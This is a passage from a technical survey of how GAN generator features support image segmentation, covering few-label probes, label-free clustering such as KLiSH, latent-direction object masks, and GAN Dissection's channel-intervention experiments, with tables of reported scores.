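ΔT⁽ᵏ⁾ = η Σₚ (yₖ(p) − qₖ(p)) xₚ

where η is the step size, xₚ is the feature vector of pixel p, yₖ(p) is 1 if the pixel's label is k and 0 otherwise, and qₖ(p) is the probability that the probe currently gives to k. Each step adds the vectors of pixels labelled k and subtracts the vectors of all other pixels. After any number of steps, T⁽ᵏ⁾ is still a weighted sum of training vectors, so a new pixel x gets the score

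T⁽ᵏ⁾x = Σₚ aₖ(p) (xₚ · x)

with aₖ(p) positive for pixels labelled k and negative for the rest. The hair score of a new pixel is thus its similarity to the labelled hair minus its similarity to everything else in the labelled image.

For example, let the training set be one hair pixel with features (3, 1, 2) and one face pixel with features (1, 3, 0). At the start both classes have probability ½. One step with η = 1 gives hair the weights ½(3, 1, 2) − ½(1, 3, 0) = (1, −1, 1) and gives face the opposite weights. If hair in another image has the features (4, 1, 1), its hair score is 4 and its face score −4, which is correct. If that image's hair instead had the features (0, 4, 1), the scores would be −3 and 3, and the probe would label it as face. (Xu and Zheng used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the formula only approximates their probes.)

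A classifier trained on one image can score badly even when the features are good, so a low score says less about the features than a high one. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside GANs, using combined features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. A small classifier trained on these features from one labelled face reached an mIoU of 45.4. The same features gave 66.9 when each new pixel was labelled by comparing its features directly with those of the labelled face.

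### Few-label probes on generated images

In *Learning High-Resolution Domain-Specific Representations with a GAN Generator* (2020), Galeev, Sofiiuk and colleagues built an early decoder of this kind. They generated 20 faces with StyleGAN and marked the hair in each by hand, choosing hair because its long, narrow strands make it hard to segment. Their decoder reduces the features from each of the generator's blocks to 32 channels and merges them through small convolutional blocks. It has a sixteenth as many parameters as the decoder of DeepLabV3+, a standard segmentation network, but it is nonlinear and uses features from neighbouring positions. On 30 other generated faces, also labelled by hand, it produced reasonable masks after training on one image, and its accuracy improved only slowly beyond ten training images.

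That experiment had only two classes. Xu and Zheng trained their linear probe on 1, 4, 8 and 16 StyleGAN2 images using the full set of classes, again with labels from a teacher segmenter. They redrew the generator's noise inputs at every training step, so the fine detail varied slightly between steps even with a single training image. The table gives the average mIoU of five runs and the largest deviation of any run from that average.

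| Labelled images | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 ± 5.2 | 21.5 ± 3.7 | 19.7 ± 3.4 |
| 4 | 64.8 ± 1.0 | 36.5 ± 2.7 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |
| 8 | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 38.6 ± 2.4 | 26.3 ± 0.8 |
| 16 | 70.2 ± 3.0 | 42.2 ± 1.1 | 27.7 ± 0.8 |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

Xu and Zheng call the few-label probes comparable to the fully trained ones. That is generous given the ten-point gap, but the fully trained probes used 3,200 times as many images as the sixteen-image probes.

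Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a probe cannot learn a class that is missing from its training images. If the one labelled portrait has no hat, glasses or earrings, the probe cannot learn those three classes, which contribute about 7 points to the fully trained LSE's average on faces. The one-image probe is 24 points behind, so most of its shortfall must have other causes.

Objects missing from the training image, such as clocks and ceiling fans, can't explain the low bedroom score either. If one image were enough to segment walls, floors, ceilings, beds and windows as well as the fully trained LSE does, and the other eleven classes all scored zero, the mIoU would be 27.0. The actual average was 21.5. One bedroom image is evidently too little even for the largest surfaces, unless several of the five training images lacked some of them. For churches, the same calculation gives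 16.9 with buildings and sky alone and 23.8 with trees added. The one-image score was 19.7, about what a probe would get if it recognized buildings, sky and some of the trees.

The fixed layout of portraits may also explain part of the contrast between faces and rooms. Copying the one labelled mask onto every other portrait and scoring the result would be a useful control. Without it, the score of 55.6 on faces overstates how much the probe learned about the features of eyes and noses, by an unknown amount.

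### Face parts from one to ten labels

Tritrong and colleagues wanted to segment the parts of objects in real photographs, and their pipeline has four steps:

1. Train StyleGAN2 on unlabelled photographs of one kind of object.
2. Generate a few images, record their feature vectors and draw masks for them by hand.
3. Train a small segmentation network on the feature vectors and masks.
4. For a new photograph, use GAN inversion and apply the small network to the features of the reconstruction.

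They followed these steps for cars and horses. For faces, they didn't draw masks but used portraits from CelebAMask-HQ, which already have them. These portraits presumably had to be inverted too. The test portraits came from the same collection. Unlike Xu and Zheng's scores, theirs therefore measure agreement with masks drawn by people, and inversion errors lower the probe's scores.

They gave more labels to two of the probes from the previous section, the per-pixel network with two hidden layers and the large convolutional network, which covers a window about 60 positions wide. The scores are again weighted IoU:

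| Labelled faces | Per-pixel, 10 classes | Convolutional, 10 classes | Per-pixel, 3 classes | Convolutional, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 77.2 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 83.5 |

With ten classes, the convolutional network's lead grows from about 4 points with one labelled image to 8 with ten labelled images. A wide window probably becomes more useful once there are enough faces to show which arrangements of parts are typical. The per-pixel network gets worse between five and ten labelled images, which more data shouldn't cause. Each entry in this table is a single score with no measure of spread, so differences of two or three points may well be noise.

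Because weighted IoU counts each class by its pixels, it can hide failures on small parts. The 4×4 portrait from the first section had an mIoU of 0.62, with 6 pixels of hair, 5 of face, 4 of background and 1 of eye in its reference mask. Its weighted IoU is

(6 · 5/6 + 5 · 5/6 + 4 · 4/5 + 1 · 0) / 16 ≈ 0.77

because the missed eye counts for only a sixteenth instead of a quarter. The real scores show the same effect. With ten labels, the convolutional network's weighted IoU is 85.2, but its IoU is 27.0 for ears and 23.6 for clothes, and the plain average of its ten classes is 68.2. It would therefore be a mistake to set Tritrong and colleagues' 77.9 for one label beside Xu and Zheng's 55.6, which is an unweighted average over 15 classes, including hats.

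Tritrong and colleagues trained a UNet directly on photographs and masks to see how many labels a conventional method would need. It took about 150 labelled portraits to match their one-label network and about 500 to match their ten-label one. However, the UNet learned only from labelled portraits, while StyleGAN2 had already trained on 70,000 unlabelled ones. Another way of learning from unlabelled photographs might need as few labels, and a later section covers Tritrong and colleagues' comparison with several such methods.

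### From generated images to photographs

Inversion is the weak step in this pipeline. It is slow because each photograph needs many passes through the generator, and it tends to fail on photographs unlike the training set, such as those with an off-centre face or several faces.

Tritrong and colleagues use a method they call auto-shot segmentation to segment ordinary photographs without the generator. They generate 5,000 images, segment them with the few-label network and train a UNet on the results, which is a form of distillation. During training they also flip, rotate, shift and rescale the images, which allows the UNet to segment several faces of different sizes at once. The UNet learns from the few-label network's raw class scores rather than only the winning class at each pixel, so its training data include how uncertain each pixel was. Training on these scores raised the UNet's weighted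 IoU from 82.1 to 84.5 on faces and by about two points on horses and cars.

The UNet scores 84.5, close to the 85.2 of the ten-label network that labelled its training images. It does better on hair (84.0 against 79.2) and ears (37.3 against 27.0), and worse mainly on clothes (15.5 against 23.6). Its unweighted average is 69.9, slightly above the ten-label network's 68.2. This is most likely because the UNet segments the photograph itself, while the ten-label network can only segment a reconstruction in which an ear or a lock of hair may have moved.

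Galeev and colleagues had already used the same approach in 2020. They trained one DeepLabV3+ on generated images with masks from their decoder, and another directly on real photographs. Each method had 20 hand-labelled images to start from. They tested both on 80 photographs:

| Class | Pretrained on ImageNet | IoU, 20 labelled photographs | IoU, 20 labelled generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | Yes | 81.9 | 87.6 |
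| Car | No | 69.8 | 94.1 |
| Car | Yes | 90.5 | 96.1 |

Using the generator raises the score on cars by 24 points when the segmentation network starts from random weights, but by less than 6 when it starts from ImageNet-trained weights. For the easy task of separating a car from its background, training on photograph classification evidently provides most of what the generator does.

Galeev and colleagues also trained an encoder to predict the generator's feature maps from an image, in a method called LayerMatch. They trained it on generated images, whose features are known, then fine-tuned it for segmentation on real, labelled photographs. With 1/512 of the CelebA-HQ masks, or about sixty portraits, it reached an mIoU of 67%, compared with 62% for the same network with only ImageNet pretraining. Two other methods that used the same unlabelled photographs got 62% and 63%. Most of the gain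 came from eyeglasses, where the IoU rose from 1% to 68%, which alone adds 3.5 points to an average over 19 classes. Every method scored zero on hats. On churches, LayerMatch helped only when no more than 1/512 of the images had labels.

### Cars, horses and rare parts

Portraits are unusually uniform, so Tritrong and colleagues also tested cars and horses from PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn part masks. They cropped each photograph to the object with the collection's own bounding boxes. On cars, they compared auto-shot, trained from ten labelled images, with a fully supervised network from 2015:

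| Car part | Auto-shot, 10 labels | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Window | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| Wheel | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Light | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Licence plate | 17.8 | 41.7 |
| Background | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| Unweighted mean | 52.2 | 58.7 |

Auto-shot matches the older network on large parts but falls far behind on lights and plates. Excluding the background class, it scores 47.9, while a newer supervised method scores 66.5. On horses, auto-shot also does better on large parts, scoring 70.5 on the neck and torso but 19.9 on tails. Its overall score of 53.1 is below the 60.2 of a method trained on more than 300 annotated images with extra keypoints.

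Few-label methods have since improved by using features from other networks. With one labelled image, Dai and colleagues' method scores 65.2 on cars and 66.9 on horses, compared with the 52.2 and 54.3 they list for auto-shot with ten. The two methods score almost the same on faces, at 72.0 and 70.7. GAN features evidently work best where the photographs are most alike.

The parts that auto-shot misses are mostly small, but size can't fully explain the misses, since auto-shot scores 75.4 on eyes, which are also small. Eyes look much the same in every portrait, whereas tails change position, plates appear at any angle and clothes vary widely. Tritrong and colleagues suggest variety as the reason for the low score on clothes, and ten examples would cover little of it.

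The results with one label are examples on generated images, without scores. After training on one labelled image of a car, the network found wheels and windows on cars seen from other directions. This is better evidence of shared features than the face scores are, because the wheels are not in the same place in every picture. The network made mistakes on unusually large or small cars and on cars that the generator had drawn badly. One labelled horse was not enough, and the network often labelled the rider as part of the horse. If the labelled image had no rider, the network had no example of a person as background, and a rider's features may well be closer to a horse's than to those of grass or sky.

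Manerikar and Kak (2023), in *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images*, measured such false alarms. They retrained Tritrong and colleagues' network on one label and checked how often its predictions of rare parts were correct, counting those with an IoU above 0.5 as correct. Its precision was 69% for riders and 32% for eyeglasses. Zhang and colleagues' DatasetGAN, which is normally trained on more labels, had a precision of 65% for riders and 14% for eyeglasses.

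Manerikar and Kak blame the size of the feature vectors, which they consider too large to learn from one sample. Their remedy is to compress each vector to 512 numbers before using any labels. They change the style at one layer to get two versions of a generated image, then train the compression to put the same pixel in the same cluster in both. With one label on top of this, precision rose to 90% for riders and 58% for eyeglasses. The weighted IoU on faces rose only from about 51 to 54, partly because rare parts have so little weight in it. (Their scores are far lower than Tritrong and colleagues' because they use 19 face parts and seem to leave the background out of the average.)

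*Leveraging GAN Priors for Few-Shot Part Segmentation* (2022) also gradually fine-tunes the generator itself for segmentation. This may produce better masks, but the results are weaker evidence about what a GAN learns from images alone, because fine-tuning on the labels changes the features.

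## Finding objects and parts without labels

In every experiment so far, a person or a teacher segmenter chose the classes before training began. A probe for eyebrows finds them if the features allow it, but it might do equally well on an arbitrary patch of forehead outlined in every portrait. Its success therefore doesn't show that eyebrows form a distinct group in the features. Label-free methods use an algorithm to divide the image without a list of classes. The resulting regions include eyes, pillows and whole birds, but also meaningless pieces of hair. These regions depend on both the features and the algorithm's definition of a group, so either could be the reason a part is missing.

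### Clustering features by direction

Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, wanted to change one part of a generated picture, such as the eyes or a pillow, without using any masks. They located the parts in StyleGAN as follows:

1. Generate 200 images and record the feature map of one layer for each.
2. Normalize every channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
3. Pool the feature vectors from all positions in all images, without recording where each came from. For a 32×32 layer, this gives 204,800 vectors.
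4. Divide the pool into K clusters with spherical k-means.

Spherical k-means groups feature vectors by direction and ignores their length, as the LSE does. It starts from K unit vectors, the centroids. It assigns each feature vector to the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, then replaces each centroid with the average direction of its members, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing.

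Step 3 makes the result more convincing. The algorithm has no record of position, so it can't group pixels just because they are adjacent, or because noses are always near the middle of a portrait. If the eyes of 200 people end up in one cluster, their features must be similar. (Position could still have some influence through the features themselves, which may encode it.)

The first 32×32 layer gave the most meaningful clusters, which matched eyes, noses and mouths in portraits, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. Collins and colleagues judged this by eye and report no score. They tried several layers and values of K, kept the combination that looked best, named the clusters after looking at five to ten images, and merged any that covered the same part. Their result shows that some layer and some K give recognizable parts, but not that the features vary mainly by part.

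### Using clusters to edit one part

Because a style acts on the whole image, an edit stays local only if the channels it changes are active mainly in one region. Collins and colleagues measured this for each channel c and cluster k:

M(k, c) = average of A_c² · U_k over all images and positions

Here A_c is the channel's normalized value, and U_k is 1 inside cluster k and 0 outside it. Because each channel has a variance of one, its values of M add up to 1 over all the clusters, so M(k, c) is the share of the channel's activity that falls within cluster k. They resized the cluster maps to compute these shares for every layer.

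To transfer the eyes of a reference face to a target face, they changed the target's style scales:

new scale = target scale + q · (reference scale − target scale)

Each channel has its own q, between 0 and 1. The method ranks the channels by their share in the eye cluster, then sets q to 1 in that order for as long as the total of their shares outside the eyes stays within a fixed budget. Suppose three channels have eye shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.5. The first uses 0.1 of the budget and the second uses 0.3. The third would need 0.7, but only 0.1 is left, so the edit copies only the first two.

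Collins and colleagues averaged the colour changes over 50,000 edited faces. Edits to eyes and mouths stayed very local, while edits to noses also changed the rest of the face slightly. Editing a bed sometimes altered the picture on the wall. The Fréchet inception distance rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms, so the edited images were a little less realistic on average. Pasting features directly from one face into another also gave 5.4, although those images looked clearly worse, so the measure is a poor guide to the quality of these edits.

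The edits are stronger evidence than the cluster maps alone, because a cluster could reflect a pattern in the features that has no effect on the picture. The edits showed that the channels most active in the eye cluster mainly control how the eyes look.

### Why k-means splits hair and misses eyebrows

Xu and colleagues applied ordinary k-means, which uses distances instead of directions, to StyleGAN2's portraits. Even with 30 clusters, it failed to find eyebrows, lips or teeth. One reason is that classes don't bunch around their centres, as the centroid test in an earlier section showed. Differences in class size make this worse, because k-means minimizes the total squared distance between points and their centroids, and a large class contributes far more to that total than a small one.

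For example, let 1,000 hair pixels lie evenly along the line y = 0, from x = 0 to x = 10, and let 10 eyebrow pixels all sit at (5, 10). With one cluster for hair and one for eyebrows, the squared distances to the cluster centers add up to about 8,300. Cutting the hair in half and adding the eyebrows to one half lowers the total to about 3,100. Splitting the hair is therefore the better solution under the k-means objective, even though the line y = 5 separates hair from eyebrows perfectly.

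### How KLiSH merges clusters

Xu and colleagues designed KLiSH (K-means with Linear Separability Heuristic) to find groups that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. Their criterion, binary linear separability, requires a weight vector Wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k such that, for every feature vector x,

Wₖx + bₖ > 1 if x belongs to class k, and Wₖx + bₖ < −1 if it doesn't

As their SVM test showed, real features meet this criterion only approximately, so KLiSH measures how close each cluster comes. It trains an SVM to separate the cluster from all the others and computes the IoU between the SVM's prediction and the cluster. The algorithm then works as follows:

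1. Run k-means on the features of 256 images with a large number of clusters, such as 100. Most of these clusters lie within a single part.
2. Discard clusters with an unusually low IoU, such as one along the edge of an ear that mixes ear, hair and face. Run k-means again from the remaining centroids.
3. Train new SVMs and find the cluster with the lowest IoU.
4. Merge it with the cluster it is most often confused with.
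5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only one cluster is left, saving the result of every merge.

To measure confusion in step 4, KLiSH converts each SVM score s into a confidence of (s + 1)/2, limited to the range 0 to 1. Each cluster then has a list of confidences, one for every pixel, and KLiSH picks the cluster whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the weak cluster's.

In the example above, suppose k-means has cut the line of hair pixels into thirds. No straight line can separate the middle third from the other two, so the SVM for the middle third does badly and KLiSH merges that third with a neighbour. A straight line can separate the two pieces of hair that remain, so the case for merging them under KLiSH's criterion is much weaker. Something similar may have happened with real features, since KLiSH left extra clusters on the face and neck in StyleGAN2's portraits.

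### KLiSH on generated and real portraits

KLiSH cannot determine how many classes there are. A person either looks through the saved results and picks one, or sets an IoU at which merging stops. Scoring also requires matching the clusters to reference classes. Xu and colleagues used the matching that gave the highest mIoU and allowed several clusters to share a class. This favours large numbers of clusters, so scores are comparable only between methods with the same number. The table gives the best of five runs for each clustering method, next to the linear classifier trained with labels:

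| Face generator | Clusters | K-means, mIoU | KLiSH, mIoU | Trained linear classifier, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 26 | 52.6 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| StyleGAN | 30 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| PGGAN | 26 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 69.3 |

KLiSH beats k-means on all three generators, but by less than 4 points on StyleGAN2. The published k-means scores for StyleGAN2 and PGGAN are identical at 26 and 30 clusters, so k-means may have had a few more clusters than KLiSH. Two other clustering methods also scored below KLiSH. One of them, agglomerative clustering, could use only 16 low-resolution images because of its memory use.

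The gap to the trained classifier is much larger, between 26 and 40 points. Flat boundaries in PGGAN's feature space separate the parts of a face fairly well, but none of these algorithms finds most of those boundaries without labels. A poor clustering is therefore weak evidence that the features lack information about a class.

Xu and colleagues generated 50,000 portraits with KLiSH masks and trained a DeepLabV3 network on them to segment photographs. The network scored 47.2 on real portraits. A network trained the same way with masks from an LSE scored 47.1 when the LSE had one labelled image and 58.5 when it had ten.

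KLiSH and the one-label LSE fail on different classes. KLiSH scores higher on eyeglasses (25.7 against 1.9) and clothes (34.0 against 16.1), probably because it uses 256 images instead of one. It scores lower on eyes (50.4 against 72.9) and zero on hats and earrings. Xu and colleagues used 100 labelled portraits, more than the ten-label LSE had, but only to assign each of the 26 clusters to a class, which a person could do with a few clicks.

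### Finding the object by shifting the latent code

Separating an object from its background is easier and does not require the feature maps. One can change the latent code and observe which pixels change together. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, found a direction in BigGAN's latent space that turns the background white and leaves the object almost unchanged. The pixels that stay dark form the mask. However, BigGAN was trained with class labels, and a person had to pick the direction from a set of candidates.

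Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, removed both forms of supervision. They used BigBiGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet without class labels, and searched for a direction h that recolours the image according to two fixed rules:

new colour of a pixel = A₁(old colour) or A₂(old colour)

Each rule is a 3×3 matrix plus an offset. The same two rules apply to every pixel of every image, so each pair has only 24 numbers to fit. Voynov and colleagues fitted a pair of rules to each of 120 candidate directions, assigning each pixel to whichever rule predicted its new colour better. They dropped the 30% of directions with the worst fit and, from the rest, chose the one whose two rules differed most. Without this last criterion, a direction that dims the whole picture could have been chosen.

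In the chosen direction, one rule brightens pixels and the other darkens them. If colours run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel becomes roughly (0.82, 0.79, 0.71) under the first rule and almost black under the second. The mask consists of the pixels that get brighter. Fitting separate rules to each image gave nearly the same masks, with an IoU of 86 between the two versions, so a single pair of rules seems to suit all images.

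*Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) learns the direction by gradient descent instead of choosing it from a list. The loss has two terms. One penalizes changes to edges, so that objects keep their shape and place. The other rewards a change in the brightness of the centre relative to the border, on the assumption that photographers usually put the object in the middle. The method learns one direction that brightens the object and another that darkens it. It labels a pixel as part of the object if the pixel is lighter after a shift in the first direction than after a shift in the second.

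Both groups trained a UNet on the generated images and masks, then tested it on photographs. The table gives the IoU of the object alone, with BigBiGAN as the generator. ECSSD, DUTS and DUT-OMRON are collections of varied photographs, each with a mask of its most prominent object.

| Benchmark | Voynov and colleagues, random codes | Voynov and colleagues, codes from photographs | Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues |
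|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 68.3 | 71.0 | 66.4 |
| Flowers | 54.0 | 80.4 | 54.1 |
| ECSSD | 67.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| DUTS | 49.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| DUT-OMRON | 45.3 | 46.4 | 50.9 |

BigBiGAN comes with an encoder, a network that estimates a latent code for a photograph. For the middle column, Voynov and colleagues used it to generate images that resemble real photographs. The photographs came from the benchmark's own training set for birds and flowers, and from ImageNet for the other three. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues report beating the random-code version on four of the five benchmarks, though their lead on flowers is a tenth of a point. The encoder version clearly beats their method on birds and flowers, but it also used unlabelled training images from those two benchmarks.

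The masks only partly explain why these scores are well below 100. Voynov and colleagues relabelled their generated images with U²-Net, a network trained on human-annotated masks, and repeated the training. The IoU barely changed on ECSSD (67.4) and DUTS (52.5) but rose to 55.9 on DUT-OMRON. On two of the three benchmarks, the label-free masks were therefore about as useful for training as U²-Net's, and the main limitation was probably the generated images.

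### Twelve generators with one set of settings

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues also applied their method to twelve GANs without changing any settings. Using only the brightening direction, they got an IoU of 66.3 on ECSSD with BigBiGAN, 42.4 with BigGAN and 19.8 with the weakest, a GAN trained on ImageNet without class labels. They found that GANs that generated more realistic images gave more accurate segmentation, and took this as a sign that separating objects from backgrounds is important for learning to generate images.

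This correlation uses pixel accuracy, which can be high even when a network misses most of the object. With one of the GANs, accuracy on DUTS was 87.0% but the IoU was 14.9. BigGAN also goes against the trend. Voynov and colleagues report a much better Fréchet inception distance for it than for BigBiGAN (10.2 against 23.3), yet it scores 24 points lower here.

BigGAN's low score is probably due more to the search than to the generator. The direction that Voynov and Babenko picked by hand gave an IoU of 64.8 on the same benchmark. BigGAN can evidently recolour objects and backgrounds separately, but the automatic search, which used fixed settings, found a worse direction for doing so.

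Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues then segmented everyday photographs into 20 classes, reaching an mIoU of 36.5. Their GAN-based masks supplied only the outlines of objects. The class information came from another network, trained on photographs by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to produce similar features for two altered views of the same image.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

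Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Labels4Free*, started from the idea that a correctly cut-out object should still look real on a different background. They attached a small network to a pretrained StyleGAN2. It reads the feature vector of each pixel and outputs a mask value M between 0 and 1. The mask then combines two generated images:

composite = M · G(w) + (1 − M) · G_bg(w′)

A discriminator learns to tell these composites from real photographs. If the mask cuts off an ear or includes a strip of the old background, the composite has a visible flaw, and the discriminator's gradient shows how to correct the mask. The generators don't change.

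The backgrounds come from G_bg, a copy of the same StyleGAN2 with the channels of its first layer set to zero, which removes the object. Abdal and colleagues also tried photographs of places, but a discriminator easily recognizes backgrounds from a different source.

A mask of 1 everywhere would separate nothing, because the composite would be an ordinary generated image. Abdal and colleagues therefore penalized mask values between 0 and 1 and, for horses, cats and cars, masks that covered too little or too much of the picture. They also had to train the discriminator from scratch, because the method failed with a pretrained one. They suspect that the pretrained discriminator detected shadows and reflections that didn't match the new background. The method assumes that objects and backgrounds are independent, and it seems to work only with a discriminator too weak to detect that they aren't.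 Manerikar and Kak consider such methods suitable mainly for images where that assumption holds.

On generated portraits, the masks had an mIoU of 82 against those of BiSeNet, a network trained on human labels. The score rose to 90 when Abdal and colleagues kept the latent codes closer to the average, which gives more typical faces. These scores average the IoUs for the person and the background, so they aren't comparable with the object IoUs in the table above.

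### What people still decide

None of these methods needs a mask for training, but each includes decisions that a person made with some idea of the desired result:

| Method | Decisions made by people | Labels or labelled data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Layer, number of clusters, their names, which to merge | None |
| KLiSH | Number of clusters, their names | 100 labelled portraits, for matching clusters to classes |
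| *Segmentation in Style* | Text descriptions of the wanted classes | CLIP, trained on captioned images |
| Voynov and colleagues | Filters for bad masks, with exceptions for flowers | None |
| Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues | Object assumed to be central, balance between the two loss terms | Class labels in nine of the twelve GANs |
| Abdal and colleagues | Examples of typical backgrounds, limits on object size | None |

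Naming a cluster is harmless because it doesn't change the region, but choosing the layer and the number of clusters does change it. Someone who looks through dozens of clusterings and keeps the one whose clusters match eyes and mouths has supplied supervision, even without drawing any regions. A good control would be to have the same person search through clusterings of an untrained generator's features.

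*Segmentation in Style* makes a larger addition by using CLIP to find classes from a written description, which saves the user from inspecting clusters. But CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so it is unclear how much of a region's meaning comes from the GAN.

### Segmenting by shared colour changes

Feng, Gadde and colleagues (2023) object in *Network-free, unsupervised semantic segmentation with synthetic images* that methods such as Labels4Free depend on the internal features of one generator. Retraining or redesigning the generator usually means adjusting and retraining the segmentation network too. The features also take up a lot of memory at high resolution.

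Feng and colleagues' alternative uses only finished images. They keep the styles of a picture's early layers and replace those of the later layers with styles from 50 random codes. This gives 50 versions of the picture with the same layout but different colours. Each pixel has a list of 150 colour values, three from each version. K-means groups the picture's pixels by these lists, since pixels of the same object tend to change colour together. To decide which clusters are the object, they assume that it is near the centre or that the corners are background. To segment a photograph, they first use GAN inversion.

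The table compares the results with those of three other methods, using mIoU over object and background. A segmentation network produced the reference masks for generated images, and people made those for real portraits.

| Method | Hand-labelled images | Generated faces | Real portraits | Generated horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatasetGAN | 16 | 78 | 80 | – |
| Labels4Free | 0 | 88 | 86 | 62 |
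| *Segmentation in Style* | 0 | 83 | 87 | 61 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0 | 80 | 86 | 77 |

The three label-free methods perform almost equally on real portraits. Feng and colleagues' lead on horses is less informative, because they first located each horse with GLIP, a pretrained detector that finds objects from a text description. They also used GLIP for living rooms, where the mIoU was 93 for sofas and 55 for tables. The 55 overstates how well the method segmented tables, since it averages an IoU of 96 for the background with only 14 for the tables themselves.

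The method depends on the generator's structure even though it doesn't read features. It needs early layers that determine shapes and later layers that determine colours, and the switch between styles has to come at the right point. In a test on 500 generated faces with four clusters, the mIoU was 79 when the new styles started at layer 6, 78 at layer 8 and 61 at layer 12. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that generators without style mixing would need a different source of recoloured images.

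Colour changes also can't reveal every part. Feng and colleagues used the method to segment eyes and mouths, which differ in colour from the surrounding skin. A nose usually changes colour along with the cheeks, so it would be much harder to separate this way. Collins and colleagues' feature clusters include the nose, which suggests that the feature maps distinguish some parts that change colour together in the image.

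## Experiments that change the generator's features

A probe can be accurate even if the generator doesn't use the features the probe reads. Suppose channels A and B always have the same value, 1 where there is hair and 0 elsewhere, and the later layers compute colour from A alone. A probe that reads only B would find hair without error, but setting B to 0 would not change any pixels. Testing the probe on more images wouldn't reveal this, because A and B agree in every image the generator produces.

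Finding out what the generator uses requires changing its features and looking at the resulting image. Such experiments show that small groups of channels in a GAN control whether people, curtains or trees appear. A linear probe could be tested in the same way, by shifting the features along the probe's direction. This has worked in a diffusion model, but the GAN studies below all change something else.

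### Matching one channel to one kind of object

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied PGGANs trained on scenes such as living rooms, kitchens and churches. Like Xu and Zheng after them, they assumed that the features contain information about every visible object. They asked whether the generator represents an object in a few channels of its own, so that drawing a tree depends almost entirely on the tree channels.

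They first compared every channel with the masks of a segmentation network that recognizes 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials. For channel u and class c, they enlarged the channel to image size, marked each pixel where its value exceeded a threshold t, and computed

IoU(u, c) = average of |marked ∩ mask| / average of |marked ∪ mask|

The averages are taken over many images before the division, so a stray marked pixel in an image without trees has little effect on the score, unlike in Xu and Zheng's version.

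The threshold is the value of t that maximizes I/H on a separate set of images. I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the marks give about the mask, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 if the marks match the mask exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

One channel in the third layer of a dining room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. A channel in the fourth layer of a living room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These scores are modest partly because both layers have 8×8 grids. Each position covers 32×32 pixels of a 256×256 picture, so a single channel can't trace an outline.

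Bau and colleagues counted a channel as matching a class if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy above 75%. This rule is lenient enough that a channel unrelated to the class can pass. Suppose a class covers a tenth of all pixels and a channel marks a random tenth. The two overlap on 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053. They also agree on 82% of the pixels, so the channel meets both thresholds.

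A check with human raters is more reassuring. For each of the 512 channels in the fourth layer of a living room generator, five to nine people described the image patches where the channel was most active. For 201 channels, at least half of the answers used the same word. The automatic method labeled 154 of these channels, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. In one of the failures, people wrote "sofa" after seeing the twenty images that activated the channel most, but across a thousand images the channel responded mostly to ceilings.

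### Matching channels by layer and by model

In the living room generator, the number of matching channels rises steeply after the first layer and the matches later change in kind:

| Layers | Grids | What the channels match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×4 | 2 of 512 channels match a class, both the top of the ceiling |
| 4 | 8×8 | 245 of 512 match: 86 objects, 149 parts, 10 materials |
| 5–7 | 16×16 and 32×32 | Many objects and parts |
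| 10–14 | 64×64 to 256×256 | Mostly materials, edges and colours |

This agrees with the evidence from StyleGAN, whose styles also control objects mainly in the 8×8 and 16×16 layers. In the count of 149 parts, a "part" can be the left half of a sofa as well as a person's head, because Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object to their list of classes. If the human check used the same generator, people had no agreed word for about 90 of the 245 matching channels.

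More than one channel usually matches each type of object. In the living room generator's fourth layer, 65 channels match sofas, and in the dining room generator's third layer, 31 channels match tables or parts of tables.

Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of PGGAN. When the discriminator was given statistics about how varied a batch of images was, the pictures became more realistic and the number of classes with a matching channel rose by more than 40%. Normalizing the feature vector at every position then raised the number of matching channels by 19%. The number of matching channels, the number of classes and the average IoU also all grew during a single training run on bedrooms.

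That growth is the closest these experiments come to a comparison with an untrained generator. It probably overstates the change inside the network, because the count depends on a segmentation network that needs recognizable images. When an older GAN generated distorted bedrooms, the segmentation network labeled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings.

### Switching channels off and forcing them on

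A match doesn't make a channel a cause, as channel B in the opening example shows. Bau and colleagues therefore split a layer's features into a chosen set of channels U and all the others, and ran the rest of the generator, f, on altered values:

image with U off = f(0, other channels)

image with U on = f(k, other channels)

The constant k holds each channel's average value at positions where the object is present. The average causal effect of U on class c is then

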